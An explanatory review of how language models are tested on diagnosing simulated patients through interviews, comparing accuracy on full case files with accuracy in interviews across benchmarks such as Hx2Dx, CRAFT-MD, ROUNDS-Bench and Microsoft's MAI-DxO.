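# Diagnosis by language models in simulated patient interviews: how reliable it is and how the interview format shapes the result

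## How a language model is tested by interviewing a simulated patient

Millions of people already bring medical questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually measure the models' medical ability with written examination cases, on which the best models now score close to full marks. Unlike patients, these cases provide all the information at once. Since 2023, researchers have therefore also used tests in which the model has to question a patient, usually another program that plays the part from a script, and reach a diagnosis from the answers.

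*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), a collection of diagnostic dialogues, illustrates the difference with a patient who has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness in both eyes if untreated. A finished summary of the case might list a three-week headache, a scalp that hurts to the touch, jaw pain on chewing and loss of part of the field of vision. Making the diagnosis from that summary is a test of knowledge, and a good medical student would probably get it right. In the interview, the patient says only that the headache has lasted about three weeks and won't go away.

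Chouayfati and colleagues sketch two interviews that begin with that sentence. In one, the model asks about the scalp, jaw and eyesight, the patient confirms symptoms in all three, and the model diagnoses giant cell arteritis. In the other, the model immediately narrows the possibilities to migraine or tension headache, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension-type headache. The patient answers truthfully both times. The facts needed to diagnose giant cell arteritis were available in the second interview too, but the model never asked for them.

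Whoever wrote the summary had already picked out the jaw pain from everything the patient might have mentioned, and had left out the screen time. In an interview, the model must find the relevant details itself. It has to form a few hypotheses from one vague sentence, choose questions that distinguish between them, and decide when it has enough information. Doctors rely heavily on this skill. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies suggesting that in some settings 60 to 80% of diagnoses come from taking the patient's history alone.

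### The four roles, and one short encounter

An interview test has four roles. The *doctor model* is the language model under test, which asks the questions and gives the diagnosis. The *simulated patient* is a program, nearly always another language model, that answers from a *patient script*, the list of facts it may reveal. A third program supplies the results of examinations and tests, since a patient can report a sore jaw but not a blood count. The *judge model* compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) divided the roles this way, and many later benchmarks are similar.

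*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) is a strict version of this test that turns 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews. Each case contains a one-sentence referral, a script for the simulated patient, a record of every examination and test in the original report, and the diagnosis that the treating doctors established. The doctor model starts with only the referral, which gives the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. On each turn it may ask a question, request a test, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter. The script leaves out the test results and the diagnosis so that the simulated patient cannot reveal them.

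Under those rules, the headache case might go as follows. The referral mentions a headache of three weeks. The doctor model asks whether the scalp hurts to the touch, and the simulated patient says yes in everyday words, but doesn't mention the jaw because the question was not about it. The doctor model then asks about problems with chewing and eyesight, and the patient confirms both. Next, the doctor model requests a biopsy of the temporal artery, at the side of the head. If the original doctors took one, the third program returns their finding as they recorded it. Otherwise, it reports the test as unavailable and does not invent a result. The doctor model then gives giant cell arteritis as its final diagnosis, and the judge model marks this correct.

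"Temporal arteritis" should also count as correct, since it is another name for giant cell arteritis. "Some inflammation of the blood vessels" would probably be rated partly correct, the grade for an answer that names the right kind of disease without the detail. "Tension-type headache" is incorrect. Ravenda and colleagues count partly correct answers as successes in their main figures because such an answer would send the patient to the right specialist. They separately report figures that count only fully correct answers. A doctor model that has not given a diagnosis after 50 turns must give one based on the information it has.

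Each case can also serve as its own control if the doctor model is tested on it in two conditions. In the *full-case condition*, the model receives all the evidence in one prompt. In the *interview condition*, it starts with little of the evidence and has to ask for the rest. The *interview loss* is accuracy in the full-case condition minus accuracy in the interview condition on the same cases, in percentage points. Ravenda and colleagues put exactly the contents of x₀, S and R, including images, into the full-case prompt, so the doctor model could in principle obtain all the same evidence in the interview.

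The comparison is still slightly biased in favor of the full-case condition, because a complete file also shows which tests the treating doctors chose to order. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may point to the diagnosis by themselves. For example, a temporal artery biopsy in the file, whatever its result, suggests that a doctor suspected arteritis.

In an early automatic consultation test, *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2023) split medical licensing exam questions into the patient's facts and the task. ChatGPT played the patient, and the models being tested interviewed it. ChatGPT-3.5 then answered the final question from every transcript, so the interviewers differed only in the information they had drawn out. For comparison, the test also measured accuracy when the final question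 came with all the facts, and when it came with only the patient's opening request, such as a question about chest pain after eating. On 1,127 questions from one examination set, accuracy was 53.5% with all the facts and 35.5% with only the opening request. The best interviewer, an open model that the researchers had trained on sample consultations, reached 40.2%, recovering about a quarter of the gap. All these models are now very old, so the test's design is more useful today than its scores.

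### The examination behind the format

Medical schools faced a similar problem decades earlier. In a traditional clinical examination, students met different patients and examiners, so a mark depended partly on luck. *Assessment of Clinical Competence using Objective Structured Examination* (Harden, Stevenson and colleagues, 1975) introduced a structured alternative, now known as the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE). Candidates rotate through timed stations. At many of these, an actor follows a script for a particular illness and an examiner marks the candidate against a checklist. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in German-speaking countries, a station takes 5 to 15 minutes, and more than ten stations can be enough for good reliability.

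Like the exams in which medical students interview actors, interview benchmarks use a fixed script, limit time or turns, and give every candidate the same patient. The simulated patient used by Ravenda and colleagues also answers as the actors do, briefly and only what the doctor model asked. If it recited half the script in reply to "tell me more", the model would be working from a summary again, and the test would reward models that ask few questions. With 1,000 cases instead of a student's ten stations, the result depends much less on which cases happen to be chosen.

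Other parts of the OSCE carry over less well. A text chat has no physical examination, and most interview benchmarks take their headline figure from the final diagnosis alone, whereas an OSCE examiner marks how the candidate works. In *LLM-Mini-CEX*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the marking sheet as well. They adapted a scale that senior clinicians use when they watch a doctor at work, trained a patient simulator on 120,000 medical dialogues, and asked ChatGPT to do the marking. ChatGPT agreed with the human experts every time on whether the doctor model had shown respect and empathy, but in only 57.6% of cases on whether the diagnosis was accurate. The judge was a 2023 model, but the result is a reason to check a judge model on the diagnosis rather than on an easier item.

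Tu and colleagues stayed closest to the original examination by keeping human actors as the patients. Twenty primary care doctors and AMIE, a language model system from Google, interviewed the actors by text chat in 149 scenarios. The actors did not know whether they were talking to a doctor or AMIE, and specialists graded the results. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one more often than the doctors' lists did, and the specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 scales. The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, so the format suited AMIE better.

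### How far one answer should move a diagnosis

A diagnostician keeps a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases that are still possible, ideally with a probability for each. Each of the patient's answers should change those probabilities by the amount Bayes' theorem gives.

Suppose only two diseases are possible, A with a probability of 30% and B with 70%. A symptom occurs in 80% of people with A and 10% of people with B. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have A, and 240 of those have the symptom. The other 700 have B, and 70 of those have it. So 310 patients would say yes to a question about the symptom, and 240 of them have A. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of A from 30% to 240/310, or 77%.

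The same calculation is quicker with odds. The symptom is eight times as common in A as in B (80% versus 10%), and statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*. The odds of A against B start at 3 to 7, and multiplying by 8 gives 24 to 7, which is again 77%. If a different symptom had the same ratio, and the two symptoms occurred independently among patients with the same disease, a second "yes" would raise the odds to 192 to 7, or 96%. The order of the two answers makes no difference because the ratios are multiplied.

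A "no" also changes the probability of A, which drops to about 9% but not to zero, because 60 of the 690 patients without the symptom have A. *Unilateral Arteritic Anterior Ischaemic Optic Neuropathy (AAION) as a Presenting Manifestation* (Yakub, Muda and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with giant cell arteritis who went blind or nearly blind in one eye without having headache, scalp pain or jaw pain.

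A symptom that is equally common in A and B has a likelihood ratio of 1, so asking about it wastes a turn. The failed headache interview partly had this problem, because people with all sorts of headaches are stressed and look at screens.

The 77% figure is based on the assumption that everyone with the symptom says yes and everyone without it says no. If some patients say yes without having the symptom, a "yes" is weaker evidence.

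### Three meanings of "reliable"

Most benchmarks report the share of cases a model diagnoses correctly. That figure doesn't measure whether the model would reach the same diagnosis if it interviewed the same patient again. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so on a second run the doctor model may ask a different question, get a different answer and reach a different diagnosis.

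A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how reliably it would be right again if the interview were repeated. Two models could both score 60% over ten cases, with one getting the same six cases right on every run and the other getting each case right on six runs out of ten. A clinic could make some use of the first model if it knew which cases that model handles, but the second would have a 40% chance of being wrong about each patient. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measured how often a model gets the same case right, as the share of ten sampled answers that are correct, but it held the evidence fixed. In a repeated interview, the evidence can vary as well. Ravenda and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which suppresses the random choice of words. This makes comparisons between models cleaner but leaves the variation between runs unmeasured.

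The remaining sense is being right on sufficient evidence. A model that says "giant cell arteritis" on hearing of a three-week headache scores a point for accuracy, and it has guessed. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, give an exact test for this. Each of their cases has ten candidate diagnoses, and the findings arrive one per turn. Let C(t) be the set of candidates still compatible with the findings after turn t, and y* the correct diagnosis. The *sufficiency point* is

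t* = min { t : C(t) = {y*} },

the earliest turn at which only the correct diagnosis is left. A diagnosis before t* is *premature*, whether or not it turns out to be right. The finding that settles a case can be quite specific. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* gives the example of Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells from birth: only the biopsy confirms the diagnosis.

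Others take the evidence into account in the score. *MDDial* (2023) proposed a single score that ties the diagnosis to the symptoms found, as an indicator of reliability. Chouayfati and colleagues propose to credit a correct diagnosis only if the model also asked about enough of that disease's symptoms. They weight each symptom by how often the disease produces it, from 1.0 for always present to 0.1 for very rare. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) separately scored the interviews that had brought out enough information to support a diagnosis. Every model's diagnosis score was 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on those than on all interviews together, with final scores between 2.82 and 3.81. Feng and colleagues fix the evidence and judge only the timing, while the other checks also hold the model responsible for its questions.

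### From 2023 to 2026

Tests in 2023 established that one language model could play the patient and another could do at least some of the marking, which made it practical to run large numbers of interviews. Larger interactive benchmarks followed in 2024 and 2025. Schmidgall and colleagues added test results and medical images, CRAFT-MD compared conversations with written versions of the same cases, and MediQ examined whether models ask for missing information. Accuracy usually fell in conversation, but too many things changed at once to identify the cause. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) objected that earlier multi-turn tests had not controlled how information was spread over the turns or checked that none was lost when a written case became a conversation. Several experiments in 2026 varied one thing at a time. Feng and colleagues presented the same findings in a different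 order. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models misleading suggestions that contained no new clinical evidence, and the models sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis. *DIPSY* (2026) kept the simulated patient and the judge the same while five doctor models conducted psychiatric interviews, and found that models with similar accuracy could conduct them very differently.

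## How much accuracy is lost when the model must interview

Written as a formula, the interview loss of a doctor model m is

L(m) = A_full(m) − A_interview(m),

where A_full(m) and A_interview(m) are the percentages of cases it diagnoses correctly in the full-case and interview conditions. Ravenda and colleagues use this formula for their Hx2Dx test and call the result the "gathering loss".

Both percentages must come from the same cases, because cases vary widely in difficulty. Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had 15 models interview simulated patients. Most of the models averaged more than 50% on patients built from exam questions, while the average on patients built from published case reports was below 35%. Measuring full-case accuracy on exam questions and interview accuracy on case reports would therefore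 show an apparent loss of 15 points or more, even if interviewing did not lower accuracy at all.

Using the same cases also makes it possible to see where the loss comes from. Suppose that, out of N cases, the model gets b right only from the full file and c right only in the interview. The cases it gets right both times, or wrong both times, cancel out, so

L = 100 × (b − c) / N.

The number c, which counts cases the model gets right in the interview but wrong from the full file, need not be zero. The model may guess well in an interview, or an irrelevant finding in a long file may mislead it. The interview loss is a net figure, so it can be smaller than the number of cases the model gets wrong only in the interview.

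### Seven models on 1,000 published cases

Hx2Dx has strict rules and is probably the most careful comparison of this kind so far. Its case reports date from September 1992 to June 2026. Ravenda and colleagues removed every patient who could not speak at the first examination, such as those in a coma or on a ventilator, because a relative would have had to answer for them.

The seven doctor models all accept images, which the cases require. They range in size from Ministral 8B, with 8 billion parameters, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 763 billion. Each diagnosed all 1,000 cases in both conditions. The figures below count partly correct answers as successes.

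| Doctor model | Full case (%) | Interview (%) | Interview loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 |

Every model lost at least 24.8 points of accuracy when it had to interview the patient, and every loss was statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna correctly diagnosed a net 365 fewer patients in 1,000.

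GPT-6 Luna and Ministral 8B lost similar numbers of points, but GPT-6 Luna started from a much higher score, so it lost a smaller share of its accuracy. It lost 44% of its full-case accuracy, while Ministral 8B lost 61%. GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each lost about a third.

The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Luna the best of the seven models when given the full file but third as an interviewer, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A hospital that chose a model for taking patient histories by its score on written cases would have picked GPT-6 Luna over two better interviewers. When the other models diagnosed from the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, they all did better than with their own, so poor questioning explains much of the loss.

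There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of these numbers. First, the seven models did not include the largest ones from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and Ravenda and colleagues say that larger reasoning models need to be tested before anyone can generalize from the results. Second, the *New England Journal of Medicine* picks cases for their teaching value, so they tend to be rare or odd. Third, some of the reports were probably in the models' training data. That would help a model more when it sees the whole case than when it has to piece the case together, because the whole case resembles the published text. If so, part of the measured loss comes from the model being less able to recall the published report. Ravenda and colleagues suggest comparing older and newer reports to measure this effect.

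### Older models, and the 468-case test

Earlier models had shown the same drop in accuracy. AgentClinic, in 2024, was one of the first tests in which the doctor model had to order examinations as well as ask questions. CRAFT-MD is more useful for measuring the drop because it gave the models each case in several forms. Johri, Jeong and colleagues describe it in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*. They started with 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and had GPT-4 and three weaker models diagnose them.

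With four answer options, GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the written cases and 62.7% after interviewing a simulated patient, a loss of 19.3 points. GPT-3.5 lost 19.0 points and Mistral-v2-7b lost 21.1. LLaMA-2-7b lost only 7.6, but its score had less room to fall because it was 39.5% on the written cases and picking options at random would give 25%.

Two further conditions in CRAFT-MD help explain the loss. In one, the model diagnosed from the patient's opening description without asking any questions. GPT-4 scored 52.0%, compared with 62.7% after a full interview, so its questions added only 10.7 points. In the other, a program rewrote the finished conversation as a single paragraph, adding nothing, and the model diagnosed from that. This raised GPT-4's score to 66.9%. About 4 of the 19 lost points therefore came from having the facts scattered over a dialogue. The other 15 came from differences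 between the facts in the original case and those that came out in conversation.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on 468 cases, 78 for each of six areas of medicine, such as heart disease and infections. Their test, ROUNDS-Bench, is different from ROUNDS, which measures the effect of misleading suggestions. The doctor model starts with the patient's basic details and chief complaint (the problem the patient names first). The rest of the record is hidden in sections covering the history of the present illness, past medical history, physical examination, and tests. The simulated patient reveals a section only when the doctor model asks for something specific in it, so a request like "Tell me everything" gets no answer.

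Zhan and colleagues report an average fall in accuracy of 12.75 percentage points, which they write as 12.75%. Average accuracy fell from about 48% with the full record to about 35% in the interview, so the models lost more than a quarter of their accuracy. The figures for the smallest model are inconsistent, with accuracies of 14.1% and 0.9% but a stated gap of 8.1 points. Whichever number is wrong, correcting it would change the average by less than half a point. Excluding that model, the losses ranged from 8.6 to 23.7 points.

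Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest both with the full record (65.2%) and in the interview (49.4%). A 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason step by step by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost the most accuracy, falling from 47.0% to 23.3%. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored lower with the full record (42.5%) but higher in the interview (34.0%). Zhan and colleagues think this kind of training teaches a model to reason about facts it has been given but does little to help it decide what to ask next.

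The models rarely gave vaguer diagnoses when they had less information. In many cases, a model that had made the exact diagnosis from the full record made a plainly wrong one in the interview, where a cautious doctor might have named only the general type of disease. The judge also checked whether the model could support each diagnosis with the key findings from the interview, including relevant symptoms the patient did not have. These scores fell by 24.36%, nearly twice the fall in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis in 49.4% of interviews and complete evidence in 42.5%, so it was right without full support in at least 6.9% of them.

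### Why the losses differ so much

Two other tests from September 2026 widen the range further. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave models 20 turns and found losses of 13 to 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 65.8% to 26.7%. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), some models did better in the interview than with one prompt. GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points, and two smaller OpenAI models gained 8.7 and 2.4. On the same 333 tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-flash from 64.2% to 18.0%.

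| Test | Form of the answer | Interview loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD (Johri and colleagues) | four options | 7.6 to 21.1 |
| CRAFT-MD (Johri and colleagues) | free | 10.3 to 22.2 |
| ROUNDS-Bench (Zhan and colleagues) | free | 8.6 to 23.7 |
| *MedRoundsQA* | free | 13 to 39 |
| Hx2Dx (Ravenda and colleagues) | free | 24.8 to 36.5 |
| *KlinikeBench* | free | −12.9 to 46.2 |

The negative losses in *KlinikeBench* are the easiest to explain. Its one-prompt version gives the model a summary of what a clinic would record on arrival: the chief complaint, its severity and duration, age, sex, medical and family history, medications and allergies. In the interactive version the model can also use tools, so it can probably get evidence that the summary lacks. The formula measures the true interview loss only if the full case contains everything the interviewer could have found. This makes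 the 46-point drop for DeepSeek-v4-flash more striking, since the model did much worse even though it could probably get more evidence.

Turning a case into a conversation can also lose information by accident. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* checks for this by giving the model all the pieces of the conversation together in one prompt.

Answer options make the loss look smaller than it is. Without the four options, GPT-4's accuracy in CRAFT-MD fell from 48.6% on the written cases to 26.4% in the interview. That loss of 22.2 points is only slightly larger than the 19.3 points lost with options, but it is 46% of the model's accuracy on the written cases, compared with 24% with options. The options themselves help a lot. From the patient's opening description alone, GPT-4 scored 52.0% with options and 13.3% without. In the headache interview, a list that included giant cell arteritis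 would have reminded the model to ask about the jaw, but patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses.

Accuracy losses in ROUNDS-Bench also varied by disease. They were smallest for diseases of the lungs, heart and blood vessels, and largest for neurological, kidney and metabolic cases. Zhan and colleagues point out that pneumonia and coronary artery disease usually follow a standard path from symptom to test to diagnosis. To locate damage in the nervous system, a doctor needs a detailed examination of strength, reflexes and sensation, and a model working through text has to request each part. Kidney cases often depend on a combination of blood values, and the model has to order each one unprompted.

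The Hx2Dx results for lung disease seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues. Averaged over the seven models, interview accuracy was lowest in lung medicine, at 26.9% of 55 cases, compared with 51.6% of 35 cases in endocrinology, the field of hormone disorders. Ravenda and colleagues again attribute the low accuracy to where the evidence is found, which in lung disease is often scans, breathing tests, or the patient's exposure to dust or chemicals at work. The two results may be compatible, since diagnosing a rare lung disease from a medical journal is very different from diagnosing pneumonia. Ravenda and colleagues also report accuracy by specialty, whereas Zhan and colleagues compare the losses, and a field can have low interview accuracy because its cases are hard even with the full file.

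The loss must also depend on how much the simulated patient reveals per question. The Hx2Dx patient answers only the exact question, while the ROUNDS-Bench simulator finds the section of the record that matches the request and answers from that section's wording, so one good question can probably bring out more. This may partly explain why the losses in ROUNDS-Bench are lower. But the two tests also differ in their cases, models and grading. Hx2Dx counts partly correct answers, while the ROUNDS-Bench figures include only exact ones.

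Allowing the model more steps seems to help only a little, and unevenly. *KlinikeBench* tried limits of 32, 45 and 60 steps, counting both questions and uses of tools, and then no limit, while still allowing only ten turns with the patient. Under strict scoring, GPT-6 Astra completed 28%, 34%, 32% and 36% of tasks, respectively. Claude Opus 5 went from 34% to 38%, with a peak of 40% at 60 steps. These scores cover more than the diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence of how much diagnostic accuracy is lost when the model must interview.

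### Is the full case too easy?

These comparisons may be unfair to the interviewer because the full file also reveals which tests the treating doctors chose to order. This is a real concern in Hx2Dx, where many of the published diagnoses rest on a tissue sample or another decisive test. The full-case prompt leaves out the final diagnosis and the journal's discussion of the case, but it includes the test results and original images, and a pathology image can nearly give away the diagnosis. The interviewer can get the same image only if it thinks to order that test. The measured loss therefore reflects both the difficulty of having to ask and the lack of a hint that no working doctor gets.

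The interview contains a weaker hint of its own, since repeated "unavailable" replies to a model's test requests could indicate that it is pursuing the wrong diagnosis.

Even an excellent interviewer should not be expected to match the full-case score, so losses of 25 to 37 points probably overstate how much accuracy is lost to bad questioning. The interview scores themselves are unaffected because they don't depend on what was in the full file. Under the same rules, GLM 5.3 Flash got 54.4% of the cases right and GPT-6 Luna got 47.4%. Comparisons between the losses are somewhat less reliable, because a model that is especially good at reading hints would score higher with the full file and so show a larger loss, even if it asked questions as well as the others. GPT-6 Luna might be such a model.

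Researchers could measure how much the choice of tests in a case file hints at the diagnosis. They could add to each file a few normal results from tests that a careful doctor might have ordered, and see how far the full-case score drops. Or they could remove every test that the model did not request in its own interview. The difference between the full-case score and the score on this reduced file would show how much accuracy the model lost by missing those tests. The difference between the reduced-file score and the interview score would show how much it lost by questioning the patient poorly or having trouble following a long conversation.

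### Doctors under the same rules

A model that diagnoses half of its simulated patients correctly may be doing well or badly, depending on how doctors would do. Microsoft compared models with doctors in a study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026, and that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test, SDBench, which turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The cases come from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. The person or program being tested has the same choices as in Hx2Dx, but a single language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case and answers both questions about symptoms and requests for tests. SDBench also totals the estimated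 cost of the tests, which discourages ordering all of them.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for doctors who could look things up. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), doctors without reference materials got 22%. It also reports that on a second set of cases, drawn from American emergency department admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The gap narrowed from 47 points to 33 on these cases, which are closer to ordinary medicine, mainly because the doctors did better.

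MAI-DxO has one existing language model play five doctors who discuss the case before each step. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes their jobs. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and reorders it as evidence comes in. The second picks up to three tests per round, looking for ones that would favor one disease over another. A test that would come out the same either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the question about stress in the headache interview. The third argues against the group's current favorite by pointing to findings that don't fit it. The last two watch the cost of the tests and check the group's work.

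One case in the study shows the difference this can make. For several months a patient had been falling over, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests, and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's low fruit intake and earlier gastric bypass, an operation that reduces what the body absorbs from food. It ordered a vitamin C level, which confirmed scurvy. Nerve damage could have explained the weak legs but not the bleeding gums, and the third doctor's role is to catch such mismatches. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, sometimes stuck to their first idea in this way.

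In the 2025 preprint, this arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. The models received no new medical training, so the gain must have come from how they used their existing knowledge, including which questions and tests they chose. This fits the finding from Hx2Dx that much of the accuracy lost in interviews is due to poor questioning, and it suggests that better organization can recover some of that loss. MAI-DxO's 83% accuracy in a step-by-step format is about the same as GPT-6 Luna's in Hx2Dx when given the whole file. However, the two figures come from different cases and different grading, and the Gatekeeper may be easier to question than a patient who speaks in everyday words and knows no test results.

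The comparison with doctors is less fair than it appears. The doctors in the study were general internists and family doctors. According to the Korean report, the technology news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or a team would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. A family doctor who correctly diagnoses 36% of the journal's strangest cases, working alone at a keyboard, may still be good at the job. The 47% on emergency cases is probably a better guide to how doctors do in this format, though even there they could not see or touch the patient.

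The simulation also did not establish whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

The doctors' scores of 36% and 47% both come from interviews. Without scores for doctors who read the full cases, we can't tell how much accuracy doctors lose by interviewing. If doctors who read the complete files of the same cases got, say, 70% right, their loss would be about as large as the models' loss in Hx2Dx, which would suggest that the interview format lowers accuracy for anyone. If they got 45%, the models' much larger losses would suggest a particular weakness in how models ask questions.

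## Questions the model does not ask, and how it could choose better ones

One way to measure how much an unasked question matters is to remove its answer from a complete case and see whether the model still reaches the correct diagnosis. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 469 written cases. It sorted the information in each case into six categories, hid one category at a time, and had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, make a diagnosis from the rest without asking any questions.

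| Hidden category | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Laboratory findings | 19.8 |
| Imaging results | 16.6 |
| Symptoms | 7.2 |
| Physical examination | 7.1 |

The other two categories, social history and past medical history, rank lower. Removing the laboratory findings hurt diagnosis nearly three times as much as removing the symptoms, but this is weak evidence that a doctor model should spend its turns ordering tests. The experiment used exam questions and published cases, in which a test result often nearly identifies the disease. In an interview, the model also needs the symptoms to decide which test to order. The masking experiment doesn't measure that use of symptoms, because the remaining test results are already in the file.

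Hiding one thing at a time also underrates findings that can stand in for each other. Suppose a tender scalp or a painful jaw would each be enough to make a model think of giant cell arteritis. Hiding either one costs nothing, and hiding both costs the diagnosis. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, measured such joint effects. Let v be the strength of the model's preference for a diagnosis over its closest rival. The joint effect of findings a and b is then

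I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither),

which is zero if the two simply add up. They chose eight findings from each of 500 cases and scored five open models on every combination of them. Among the strongest effects of up to three findings, single findings accounted for only 18% of the total strength, and singles and pairs together for 46%. Wong and colleagues hid whole categories, which would catch some of these combinations, but not one that joins a symptom to a blood value.

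The audit also found models misreading absent findings, which matters for interviews because patients often answer "no". Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest effects and rejected 11 as clinically invalid. All 11 were cases where the absence of something had strengthened a diagnosis. For example, "no recent travel" made some models more confident of asthma. Liao, Deng and Ren had deliberately picked suspicious cases, so 11 in 130 isn't an error rate.

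### Diagnosing from a better interviewer's transcript

Masking measures how much an answer helps a model that did not have to ask for it. To measure how much accuracy the models lose through their own questioning, Ravenda and colleagues gave them another model's interviews from their Hx2Dx test. They took all 1,000 interviews by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed its final diagnoses, and loaded each interview into the other six models as if they had conducted it themselves. Each model then had to give a diagnosis without asking any more questions.

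| Doctor model | Own interview (%) | GLM's interview (%) | Gain (points) | Still below full case (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6 | 48.0 | 24.4 | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9 | 45.9 | 24.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7 | 44.9 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5 | 52.2 | 13.7 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4 | 56.3 | 8.9 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 54.1 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

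When all the models read the same interviews, the accuracy gap between the best and worst shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled with no change in its medical knowledge. It recovered 71% of the accuracy it had lost in the interview format, so most of that loss came from the questions it asked.

GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher using GLM's interviews than GLM itself, which scored 54.4%, though the difference could be chance. Luna had ranked behind GLM as an interviewer, so this result suggests that it interprets evidence at least as well as GLM but gathers it less well. Using GLM's interviews recovered only a quarter of what Luna lost when it went from the full file to its own interviews. Even GLM's interviews left out much of what the full file contains, and a model that makes better use of a full file can lose more when facts are missing. Part of the remaining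 gap has other causes, such as the hint in the file about which tests the treating doctors ordered, and the difficulty of reading facts scattered over a long conversation.

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss arises in gathering evidence, and the results for the three weakest models directly support this. However, the swapped transcripts contained GLM's written readings of the medical images, so a small model that would have misread a scan could use GLM's reading instead. GLM's questions also point to particular diagnoses, much as a biopsy in the file does. Some of the gain therefore comes from GLM's interpretation of the evidence, and the experiment probably slightly overstates the benefit of better questioning. Repeating the swap without the image readings would show by how much.

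The number of questions a model asked didn't explain its accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by about 22 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both finished after roughly 20 to 25 turns, with accuracies of 38.5% and 23.6% respectively. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were longer than successful ones by one to a few turns. This is weak evidence that length is useless, because hard cases both take longer and go wrong more often. GLM stood out only for requesting many more tests than any other model.

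### Why the decisive fact goes unasked

Models can usually recognize the important facts once they have seen them. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested this on 181 cases that the model had already solved from the full file, so a lack of medical knowledge could not explain a failure. (The model was GPT-5.5 according to the main text but DeepSeek V3.2 according to the appendix.) In one condition, the model started from the patient's first description and requested facts one at a time. In the other, called "hindsight", it saw the whole case without the diagnosis and ranked the facts it considered most useful. A fresh copy of the model then diagnosed the patient from the first description and only the top-ranked facts.

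The model diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly after requesting three facts, and 73.5% with the three facts it would have picked in hindsight. With twelve requests, its accuracy rose to 52.5%, compared with 77.3% for twelve facts picked in hindsight.

Some of this gap comes from wasted requests. Only 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% repeated something already known and 16.0% matched nothing in the case, so three requests yielded about two facts. But when Ling limited the facts chosen in hindsight to the number the model had obtained, accuracy was still 63.0% with those facts and 33.1% with the model's own. Showing the model a menu of things to ask about, with the results hidden, didn't help. On the 120 cases with a menu, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% whether or not the model saw it.

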